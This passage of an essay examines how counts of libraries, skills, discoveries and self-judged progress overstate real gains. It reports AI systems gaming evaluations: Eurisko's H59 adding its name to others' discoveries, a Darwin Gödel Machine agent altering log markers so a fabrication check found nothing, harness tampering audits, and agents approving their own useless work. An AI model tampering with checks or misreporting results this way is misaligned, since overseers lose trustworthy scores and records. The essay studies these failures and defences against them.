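Before any of this criticism, *LEGO-Prover* had offered another possible defence, that many stored lemmas can't be reused directly but "are very helpful as reference examples". It reports that 24% of the 135 validation problems solved with human-written proofs drew on retrieved lemmas. In about half of these cases the model copied a lemma, and in the other half it wrote a new one modelled on those it had retrieved.

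A search for exact copies would miss that sort of help, along with much of what human mathematicians get from a library. But the 24% measures use, not whether any lemma helped with a second problem.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tests for this looser kind of reuse by measuring how much of a lemma would have to be deleted or replaced for it to appear inside a given proof, not counting insertions. If 30 of a lemma's 40 words and symbols occur in the proof in the same order, a quarter of the lemma would have to change. Because even unrelated lemmas share some notation, the paper uses two comparison groups, lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved and lemmas that people had written for an unrelated archive.

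At high levels of similarity, the retrieved lemmas were more likely than the comparison lemmas to match at least one solution. But they were no more likely to match two solutions than lemmas the prover had never seen. The retrieved lemmas apparently helped, but each mainly helped with a single problem.

With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a verbatim copy of a retrieved lemma, and no lemma was copied into more than one proof. Some lemmas could not have been reused across problems because the search retrieved them for only one problem.

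### Paying for the library

Making a library takes computing time that could go toward more attempts at the problems. In the 2025 experiments, one LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that has a model translate the English proof directly into Isabelle. With o3-mini, a reasoning model, it cost 14 times as much. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

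| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

LEGO-Prover beats the simpler system with both of the stronger models at equal numbers of attempts, but the advantage disappears at equal cost. The samples are small, since 10% of the test set is only about 24 problems, and the comparison is between two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the library's effect. Still, it undermines the original evidence for the library. When LEGO-Prover's developers removed the library, they also removed the evolver, which ran eight of the system's 11 parallel processes, so the version that solved eight fewer problems was also doing far less computation.

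TroVE's advantage had a similar origin. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the plain model the same 15 attempts per question that TroVE gets. The plain model's accuracy was 24%, whereas the original comparison had reported 12% for the plain model and 20% for TroVE. They also found a mistake in TroVE's code that had lowered its score. The code chose a winner from each group of five programs and then voted among the three winners, instead of voting once among all 15. With this fixed, TroVE reached 25%, and its remaining one-point lead wasn't statistically significant.

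The developers built libraries, measured accuracy, and credited the library with a gain that mostly came from extra attempts. This was a mistake, not metric gaming, and even their critics call the original claims sensible. The mistake was easy to make because the success rate rose as the library grew, which looks like cause and effect. In LEGO-Prover's case, a plot of the two side by side seemed to support this, as the gap between the versions with and without a library widened while the library grew, but spending on the evolver was also growing over the same period.

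### Skill libraries in 2026

Coding agents now have a different kind of library, made up of skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, and sometimes scripts or reference material, that an agent can open when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 skills in community sources.

Many of these skills were probably never fit for general use. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked 138,133 public skill files and found at least one defect in 91.8%. Many of the files seemed to come from a single task or conversation. A defect here means a departure from the official format or from guidance on good practice, so a file with a defect can still be useful. A better test is to give agents the skills and measure how well the agents perform.

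Li and colleagues tested agents with and without skills on 87 tasks from fields such as cybersecurity and finance. Skills selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three set-ups, they also had the agent write its own skills before starting each task. Those agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than agents with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, sometimes writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but confidently worded. So an agent can add skills to its library as instructed and then do worse on its tasks.

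In the financial tasks of *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), self-written skills added only 0.005 to an average score of 0.366, while curated skills added 0.162. *Skill∞* (2026) found that self-written skills lowered the success rate from 45.5% to 42.9%, but automatically optimised skills reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-curated ones. Machines can write good skills, but producing a skill file is much easier than producing a helpful one, so the number of files is a poor measure of their usefulness.

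Weaker models sometimes build larger skill libraries than stronger ones. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put agents through five sequences of 100 related tasks and let them write or revise skills after each task. The older GPT-4o wrote 384 skills, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205. The smaller library was used more, and another model rated its skills higher (7.94 against 5.68), but the rating covered only how the skills were written, not whether they worked.

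They also ran two stronger models without a library but let them keep their earlier work and the feedback on it. Across three fields, the average score was 0.585 without a library, 0.582 with one, and 0.469 when the models started afresh on every task. Nearly all the improvement came from remembering previous tasks, and formal skills added nothing on average. The skills helped when an answer had to match a strict format, but tended to hurt on open-ended questions.

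Removing skills may matter as much as adding them. In one run of *Selm* (2026), a system that manages skill libraries, a library grew from five skills to ten and accuracy stayed at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. One run can't show which of those changes raised accuracy. But a count of skills would have made the first round look more productive, even though only the second improved accuracy.

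### Use without benefit

An obvious improvement is to count how often an agent uses its skills, instead of how many it has. Reuse is one of the checks on value that a later section covers, and it would have exposed LEGO-Prover's library at once. It can also mislead. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFlow*, measured both quantities for 11 models on 166 tasks, divided into 20 families of similar work. Each model started every family with an empty library. These are five of the results:

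| Model | Skills written per family | Tasks that used a stored skill | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 46% | +8.4 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.50 | 33% | +6.6 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.50 | 67% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 5.45 | 12% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.10 | 85% | −6.0 points |

One task is worth 0.6 points, so the scores of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen-Coder-Next barely changed. The model with the most skills gained nothing, and the model that used its skills most often completed ten fewer tasks than it had without them. Zhao and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent stores faulty logic and then keeps building on it. Each time the agent follows such a procedure, the usage figure rises.

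Definitions of use also vary widely. *LAGO* (2026) reports a reuse rate of 84.4% for an agent that hands parts of its work to stored helpers, because it took 276 helpers from its library and created 51. This rate can't be compared directly with LEGO-Prover's single lemma, because LAGO's run began with 123 helpers already in the library and the figure counts each retrieval, whether or not the retrieved text helped. The paper itself describes the rate as a measure of retrieval activity. By LAGO's definition, LEGO-Prover would also have had a high reuse rate, since it retrieved stored lemmas for many problems.

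*SkillAny* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of an agent's steps that invoke a skill. This share ranges from 31% to 56%, depending on the website. The skills are really being used, probably because of the setting. An agent that keeps returning to the same online shop has to search for products repeatedly, whereas two competition problems seldom need the same lemma.

The best evidence that a library can be worth having comes from robotics. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for robot arms in 330 simulated tasks. A model either carried skills and notes from one task to the next or started each task with an empty library. Extra computing explained LEGO-Prover's gains, but it can't explain the gains here because the model had the same development time in both cases. A separate program graded the results on starting positions that the model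 had never seen.

The library helped most when a model already succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without it, adding 12 points on average. It added 3.0 points below 30% and 0.9 points above 80%, where there was little left to gain. One skill, written to pinch the rim of a bowl that was wider than the robot's gripper, appeared in 66 later programs.

Even so, the final programs imported only 16–21% of the code modules stored in these libraries, and the most popular tenth of the skills accounted for 40–68% of all uses. Value is heavy-tailed here too. A few excellent skills can justify a library of mostly useless ones, so a low reuse rate doesn't by itself show that a library is bad. The problem with LEGO-Prover's library was that it lacked even a small group of frequently used skills.

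The experiment also separated the effect of a library's contents from the effect of the model using it. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 46.9% of attempts with no library, 42.4% with its own library, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. Its own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects, and the model kept adjusting old settings after they had failed in a new scene. Judged by a count of skills, this library would have looked like an asset, even though the model did worse with it than with none.

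### The noisy television

LEGO-Prover's library grew so large partly because a lemma only had to be correct and have text different enough from the lemmas already there. A language model can keep meeting those two conditions almost indefinitely. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, had encountered this weakness in novelty counts much earlier.

Their programs needed some reason to explore. If the only reward is at the end of a long maze, a program that moves at random may never find it and so has nothing to learn from. One solution is to pay a small bonus for visiting unfamiliar places:

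bonus = β/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the state s, meaning the situation the program is in, and β sets the size of the bonus. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore represents how much the program still has to learn about a state. It is β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth, so the program gradually moves on to other states.

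If a television in the maze shows random noise, every frame is a new pattern of dots, so it counts as a new state with N(s) = 1 and gives the full bonus of β. Even a screen of 100 black or white dots has about 10³⁰ possible frames, so the television will not run out of new ones.

If the maze has 100 rooms and the program has 10,000 steps, it collects about 1,859β by visiting each room 100 times, or 10,000β by spending every step watching the television. The count is accurate and each frame is new, but the program has nothing to learn from any of them. A television with 30 fixed channels would be much less likely to hold the program there, because after 3,000 views in total, 100 per channel, each further view would add only about β/10.

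The bonus was still a good idea. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind applied a version of it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that most programs had made almost no progress. Exact counts are useless when two screens are hardly ever identical, so they estimated how familiar each screen was. Their program explored 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it.

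In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues built the television into a simulated maze and gave the program a remote control. Their bonus depended on how badly the program predicted what it would see next, rather than on a count of visits, but noise defeats both kinds of bonus in the same way. Learning slowed drastically, although some programs did reach the goal after much longer training. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward a program for improving its predictions. Predictions of pure noise never improve, so the program soon stops getting a reward for watching the television.

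### Crystals, code and bank accounts

When people publish counts of their own tools, discoveries or other output, the headline number is usually more impressive than the details behind it. That difference alone doesn't show that anyone cheated.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, and described this as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Calculations predicted that these structures would be stable compared with the materials already in the databases. But a crystal counts as stable if its atoms have no lower-energy arrangement to fall into, so the new structures also have to be compared with one another. After that comparison, about 380,000 were still predicted to be stable.

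People wanted materials they could make and use. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

Google DeepMind's defence is reasonable. The scientific paper claimed computed stability, which is what it had counted, and other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves thought the method had promise. A long list of candidates is valuable to a chemist who can search it for something specific. The problem was that calling the candidates discoveries invited readers to treat suggestions as existing materials, so they could read too much into the total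 without anyone having padded the list.

Counting lines of code can also overstate what a system has produced. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that a large group of AI agents had written over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Outside developers who downloaded the project found that the published version wouldn't compile into a running program. Some also objected to the description of the browser as built from scratch, because it relied on existing packages for some parts.

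Cursor repaired the build within days. The programmer Simon Willison then ran the browser and got recognisable web pages with some visible faults. That is an impressive result for a week of unsupervised work, and much more informative than the number of lines. Cursor's chief executive had said from the start that the browser only "kind of" worked, and the company presented the project as an experiment in getting many agents to cooperate. The amount of code is relevant to that experiment because it shows that the agents could keep working without bringing one another to a halt. A prospective user of the browser learns almost nothing from it, since most engineers would prefer the shorter of two equally good browsers.

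In 2026, some companies ranked their staff by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models read and write, and they cost money, so the ranking rewards spending. An employee who leaves an agent rereading the same files all night will rank above a colleague who solved the problem with one good question. Token counts can help a company see whether employees have tried the tools at all, but a high rank doesn't show that someone got more done.

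At Wells Fargo, by contrast, staff did falsify the accounts they counted. The American bank set its branches demanding sales targets because it wanted customers to hold more of its products, ideally eight per household. A customer who willingly keeps a current account, a savings account and a mortgage at the same bank is likely to be profitable and to stay. But an employee can open an account far more easily than they can persuade someone to want one.

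In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that Wells Fargo employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. By then the bank had dismissed some 5,300 people. A wider review the following year raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. These are upper estimates, because the reviewers looked for suspicious patterns such as unused accounts, and some customers open an account and forget about it.

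The bank also gave investors the average number of products per household as a sign of its success, so the false accounts inflated that figure too. It dropped the sales targets in October 2016, and customers opened 44% fewer current accounts that month than a year earlier. Some of that fall must have come from people avoiding a bank in the news for fraud, so we can't tell from it how many of the earlier accounts customers had wanted. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

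## Changing the record instead of the work

The Wells Fargo employees had to open an account before they could count it. A system that can write to its own records can skip that step and change the count, the log or the name credited with an achievement. This happened in Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University around 1980.

### Eurisko and heuristic H59

Eurisko worked with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. One was to try generalising any operation that had succeeded many times. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the program applied such rules to subjects including number theory, circuit design and war games. It proposed and tested new concepts and conjectures, and wrote new heuristics.

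Eurisko was good at finding loopholes. It designed the fleets that won a national space-battle game tournament in 1981 and 1982. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat didn't mind, because the goal was to win the tournament. But the program's own scoring system also had loopholes.

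Eurisko kept a record for every concept and heuristic, divided into slots. The Worth slot rated the item's usefulness from 0 to 1,000. Energy guns, for example, started at 500 and fell to 100 as the simulated ships that carried them kept losing. Other things being equal, Eurisko ran the heuristic with the higher Worth. Another slot named the item's creator, either the person who had typed it in or the heuristic that had produced it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* reports that these slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but that more and more of them came to name heuristics.

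H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat and colleagues examined it but couldn't see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it, they found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

Lenat's account of H59 doesn't include the formula that turned credit into Worth, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose every heuristic starts at 500 and gains 10 points for each valuable conjecture that lists it as a discoverer, and Eurisko makes 50 such conjectures. A good heuristic that helped with five of them rises to 550. H59 helped with none, but it adds its name to all 50 and reaches the ceiling of 1000. All 50 conjectures may be real and correctly valued, so someone who checked only the discoveries would find nothing wrong. The harm comes later, when Eurisko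 runs H59 in preference to the heuristics that did the work.

Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code, so they could have changed any check meant to give a heuristic credit only if it contributed. A second check to guard the first would have had the same weakness. Lenat had made the program this open on purpose. It did not distinguish ordinary rules from rules about rules, and it stored even its main control loop as concepts it could edit.

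Lenat found this kind of trick "particularly difficult" to prevent, and finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of Eurisko could not modify. Eurisko could then no longer change all of its own code, but this was perhaps a small loss, since its attempts to rewrite its control code had always led to bugs.

Lenat also checked the program's results after every 12 hours or so of running, removing heuristics that looked invalid and rewarding good ones. He credited the first tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) argues that the program's success depended heavily on its user as an outside evaluator, a point that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author, had made in 1987. H59 supports this view, because the program had rated it almost perfect and only people noticed the problem.

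### A perfect score from an altered log

Today's self-improving agents also edit the code they run on. In many of them, the language model stays fixed while the agent rewrites the harness around it. A test then scores each new version, and later versions build on those that survive.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent proposes and makes a change to its own code, and the system tests the result. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Much of this improvement was probably real, because it carried over to a model not used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of a set of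 problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The altered log comes from a side experiment on a different problem. When a conversation became very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve a harness that would stop this.

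Each agent could earn up to two points on each of three tasks. It earned the first point if the log contained no fabricated tool use, and could then earn the second by using real tools every time it called the model. The harness marked real tool use in the log, and a checking program looked for imitations of those marks in the model's own text.

After 150 rounds, two agents stood out. One averaged 1.67 points and had made honest progress, for example by removing fabricated results when it determined that no tool had run. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had changed the logging so that the marks no longer appeared, which left the checking program with nothing to detect.

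The agent's instructions had told it not to change the marks, and the researchers had hidden the checking program from it. Hiding it helped, since they found that this behaviour was more common when agents could see the program. But an agent that controls what a checker reads can defeat the checker without seeing it. A comment in the agent's code described the edit as a move to a more structured format, so the edit may have begun as ordinary tidying that happened to disable the check. The selection process would have favoured it either way. This is one agent in one run with three tasks, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

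### Looking for tampering in five systems

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tried to measure how common such edits are. They define harness tampering as a change to the harness that breaks an integrity requirement in the process that runs, scores and keeps new versions. One of their examples is a long, mostly harmless update with two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving the result.

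They classify each case by where it occurs and what it violates. It can occur in execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation, which means passing material on to later rounds. There are seven requirements:

- a measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it
- a record matches what happened
- calculations and decisions follow the prescribed procedure
- the agent stays within its permissions
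- protected files remain intact
- each item names its true source
- nothing required is missing

Under this scheme, H59 falsified a source during recording. The altered log in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiment was also a recording failure, because required evidence was missing.

Nobody had labelled the tampering in real updates, so the researchers had a language model plant some. The model inserted pairs of edits into genuine updates. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one violated a requirement. The researchers then tested how well other models could tell the two edits apart. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, at 90.4%. For the audit, they chose the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. When it had to search whole updates, it found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits.

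They ran this auditor on published material from four self-improving systems and from ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit their workspaces but not their own harness. The last column gives the average number of findings still present in the best agent at the end of a run.

| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Still in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
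| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The classification is designed to ignore both intent and whether the edit helped the agent, so a wrongly labelled source counts even if no score changed. These figures are therefore not rates of cheating, and the audit doesn't estimate how much of each system's improvement was false. The Darwin Gödel Machine has findings in most rounds, yet its improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks.

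False alarms may also account for many of the findings. If the auditor wrongly flags each harmless edit with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others, it would raise at least one false alarm in 48% of clean updates containing ten edits. The true share is probably lower, because the planted edits were made to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits don't. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted cases. Wang, Zhang and Shao inspected a sample of its findings by hand, but the rates are the auditor's own counts. Even the ranking of the systems is uncertain, because larger updates give the auditor more to flag.

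### Why the changes accumulate

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds. A new version starts as a copy of its parent, so it inherits every flaw that its own edits don't remove. Selection tends to eliminate a flaw only if it lowers the score, so a flaw with no effect on the score can persist indefinitely. A flaw that raises the score makes the agent more likely to become a parent. AFlow and ScientistOne had far fewer findings, but their runs lasted no more than 20 rounds, which gave flaws less time to build up.

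*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) added tasks with self-signed security certificates to HyperAgents' benchmark. Software normally rejects these certificates, so the system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a benchmark without the added tasks. An agent has no reason to drop the instruction during those rounds if code that skips the check still passes the tests.

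### False credit, altered measurement and leaked answers

H59 and the altered log both involved false records, but each requires a different check to expose it. Leaked answers require a third check, because in that case the record may be entirely accurate. The table shows what an investigator would find in each case if an agent could really solve 50 out of 100 tasks.

| What happened | Score on record | Same answers, clean evaluator | 100 new tasks, clean evaluator |
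|---|---|---|---|
| False credit | 50 | 50 | about 50 |
| Altered measurement | 90 | 50 | about 50 |
| Leaked answers | 90 | 90 | about 50 |

With false credit, the system's total score is right and neither test shows anything unusual, but the record divides that total wrongly among the components. If a component has credit for all 50 solutions but helped with only five, the system will lose at most five when that component is switched off. Switching it off would have exposed H59, but marking the conjectures again would not.

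An altered measurement is easier to detect if the original work still exists, because an unaltered evaluator will give that work a different score. The Darwin Gödel Machine case is harder because the altered log was the evidence. An untouched copy of the checking program would have given the same perfect score from that log, so an investigator would have had to run the agent again with the logging restored.

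Re-marking does not catch leaked answers, because they are correct. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) treats leaks separately from tampering for much the same reason. Against leaks, it recommends removing the project's version history, blocking network access and grading on hidden tests, and against tampering, keeping the evaluator where the agent cannot write to it.

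### How far a protected evaluator helps

Under Shah and Kathrotia's rule, an editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. They want the grading scripts, tests and logs kept outside the agent's workspace, in storage the agent cannot change. This is close to Lenat's protected code of 1983. Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

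Protecting the grading script from edits stops the simplest kind of tampering, in which an agent changes the script to return 1.0. A system can still improve under this protection. In a small experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, an outside evaluator graded every fix on hidden tests, and a harness that evolved one part at a time went from solving 2 of 40 held-out problems to solving 16.

The problem is harder when the evaluator works correctly but the system can alter its inputs. In Eurisko, protecting the code that calculated Worth would have achieved little if any heuristic could still write to the list of discoverers. The calculation would have been correct, but H59 would still have scored 999. For the same reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine's checking program needed a log that the agent could not alter. The software that ran the tools could have kept such a log outside the agent's code.

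*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running and improving agents, points out that even in mathematical proof, an agent can raise its score by weakening the theorem it has to prove or adding an assumption. The proof checker then correctly accepts a proof of something easier. To prevent this, the theorem's statement and assumptions need the same protection as the checker.

Protecting every file may still not be enough, because the evaluator may be unable to observe what matters. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, give the example of an automatic check on whether a robot has grasped an object. The check can miss whatever its sensors don't detect, and training can then reinforce the error even if the robot alters no record. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' work, proposes running several other checkers, not used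 in training, on the accepted attempts and reporting how many they reject.

A complete history makes tampering easier to investigate. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording every self-modification as an event, so that people can replay a run, undo a change or compare what happens with and without it. Such a log would have made the edit that disabled the marks easy to find, though somebody would still have had to suspect a perfect score first. The paper offers this as a design and doesn't test it on a self-improving agent.

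Protection also preserves the evaluator's mistakes, so someone outside the system has to be able to correct it. After a correction, old scores in the archive may no longer mean the same as new ones. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if safety rules become stricter but the archive keeps its old scores, unsafe versions can keep producing offspring until somebody tests them again.

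## Judging one's own work

A system that decides what counts as progress can get credit for worthless work without tampering with its logs or tests. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a consumer web service that an AI system ran this way for about six weeks, with one agent directing the work and another carrying it out. After each cycle, the system reviewed its own conversation and analysis, and it counted the cycle as a success if it had found a new way of analysing the problem.

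The system evaluated 57 of the 61 cycles and accepted all 57. Meanwhile, visits, signups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The system detected this, but it made no difference because an analysis of why nothing was happening also counted as new analysis.

Later, a separate program began reading the outside figures and rejecting any cycle that had neither changed them nor released anything. Over the next few cycles, the system shifted from analysing to releasing changes. Park and Choi offer this only as motivation, because nobody ran a comparison. The new rule also accepted a code change or a live web page as evidence, so releases could increase without more signups.

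### Three evaluators for one signup page

To test the idea in a controlled experiment, Park and Choi had an agent try to increase signups for a service by editing a small web application. The agent could change the landing page, the sequence of steps and the marketing text. After every change, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear prompt to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The simulator reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so chance could not change the count. It ran on a separate network, and the researchers checked before each run that the agent couldn't reach it, so the agent couldn't alter the record as Eurisko's H59 had done.

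They compared three evaluators:

- **Self-report** accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit would help.
- **The judge**, a stronger model, read the files, the exact changes, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts, but not the signup counts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they warned that attractive decoration can make a page too heavy.
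- **The outcome gate** accepted a change only if the simulated signups rose.

The system kept accepted changes on the site and undid rejected ones. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, starting from about 33 signups.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. The last two columns give averages over three runs.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
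|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome gate | 8 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Because the agent always claimed success, its self-reports gave no information about which changes had worked, and the error rate from relying on them was the share of changes that failed. The agent had made the changes it reported, so these weren't overclaims, but it was wrong about their effect.

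The judge was more selective, accepting five of the eight real improvements and four of the ten changes that didn't help. A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least as well about 32% of the time, so the pilot is too small to show whether this judge could tell good changes from bad ones.

Its mistakes were reasonable. It accepted a restyled opening section with a list of benefits, which made the page heavier and reduced signups by 23, and a short endorsement above the signup button, which reduced them by 10. It also rejected the removal of a verification step (+7 signups) because this would let in unverified signups, and two rewrites (+15 and +16) because it thought they had broken some links.

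Park and Choi count these rejections as errors, but the judge may have been right. None of the simulator's four properties covers whether an email address is real or a link works. The 37.5% figure therefore measures how often the judge disagreed with the simulator, which may differ from how often it was wrong.

### From 33 signups to 104, and down to 91

The first run under self-report shows how the losses came about.

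| Cycle | Change | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two early steps | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a clear headline and signup prompt | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added an endorsement above the prompt | 98 |
| 5 | Put an email box on the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | 91 |

The agent described all six of its changes as improvements. The first three raised the count because they were sensible fixes for obvious faults in the original page. The last three sounded just as sensible, but each one lowered the count.

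The other two self-report runs also improved at first and then got worse. The outcome gate would have rejected the last three changes in this run and kept the page at 104 while the agent tried something else. But it would also have accepted the third change, and some of those nine extra signups might have come from people who gave a false address.

### When the judge can see what success is

Park and Choi also ran a control task in which anyone could check success by looking at the page. It had five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. All three evaluators had the list.

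On this task the judge made no errors. It accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected the agent's further polishing once all five were met. It needed its full input to do this, since in an earlier version of the experiment that cut off part of the input, 17% of the changes it accepted had achieved nothing. Self-report still failed, with no improvement in 50% of accepted changes, because that evaluator never looked at the list of requirements. The judge's result is consistent with EvilGenie, a coding benchmark, which found that model judges are good at spotting clear-cut hacks.

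Park and Choi conclude that the judge did badly on the first task because it had no information about how visitors respond, and that a better judge would not have helped. The first claim is convincing, since the judge could work out the size of a page from the files, but nothing in them showed how many signups a larger page would lose. I think the second claim is too strong. Counting words and steps is much easier than predicting behaviour, so the two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in what the judge could observe. The judge was also given its earlier verdicts but not the results of those changes. With those results, it might have become quite good at predicting signups.

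The outcome gate also told the agent the signup figures with each verdict. To test whether this helped, Park and Choi ran a version that returned only "accept" or "reject". It finished with an average of 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 with the figures. The runs varied widely, from 104 to 122 without the figures and from 92 to 130 with them, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, most of the gain seems to come from refusing bad changes, which doesn't require the agent to know the figures.

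### How far to trust the pilot

The outcome gate accepts only increases, so its perfect record is guaranteed by design and isn't a finding. For the same reason, the site under its control can't end below its highest point. Park and Choi did measure how often the other two evaluators went wrong.

Park and Choi also changed the definition of an error after registering the study. The registered draft counted an accepted change as an error only if signups stayed exactly the same. Under that definition, all three evaluators have zero errors, because every unhelpful change that self-report or the judge accepted on the main task reduced signups. Park and Choi therefore counted decreases too, and they report results under both definitions. The new definition is more sensible, since losing signups is worse than no change, but the study is no longer a clean test of a prediction made in advance.

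The size of the effect depends on the weights that Park and Choi gave the simulator. If endorsements had attracted its simulated visitors, some of the agent's mistakes would have been improvements. To defend the general pattern, they cite published experience with online experiments, where by some accounts about two-thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible turn out to be useless or harmful. An agent judging by plausibility is therefore likely to be wrong often on a real site too, but this evidence doesn't support any particular error rate.

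The outcome gate would also work less well on a real site. Suppose 1,000 visitors see each version of a page and about 10% sign up. Even if the two versions were identical, their signups would differ by ten or more nearly half the time by chance. That is larger than any of the last four changes in the run above. A gate that accepted every increase would let through many useless changes and reject some good ones, so it would need more visitors or a stricter threshold. The gate would also block useful maintenance that leaves signups unchanged.

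The verification step points to a problem with the target itself. Signups were a proxy for how many people want the service, but the outcome gate rewards a change that increases signups even when no more people want it. The judge's argument was better on this point, even though the judge had only read the files.

These results all come from one agent model on one main task, with three runs per evaluator. The case against self-report is still solid, because it hardly depends on the simulator. If an agent claims success every time, its reports are uninformative on any task where it sometimes fails.

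### Scores that rise during self-refinement

Asking a model to criticise and revise its own work is a common way to improve it, but this too can raise the score without improving the work. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, using 23 college application essays written by people. Over five rounds, one copy of a model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Three people then graded each version without seeing the feedback or the other versions.

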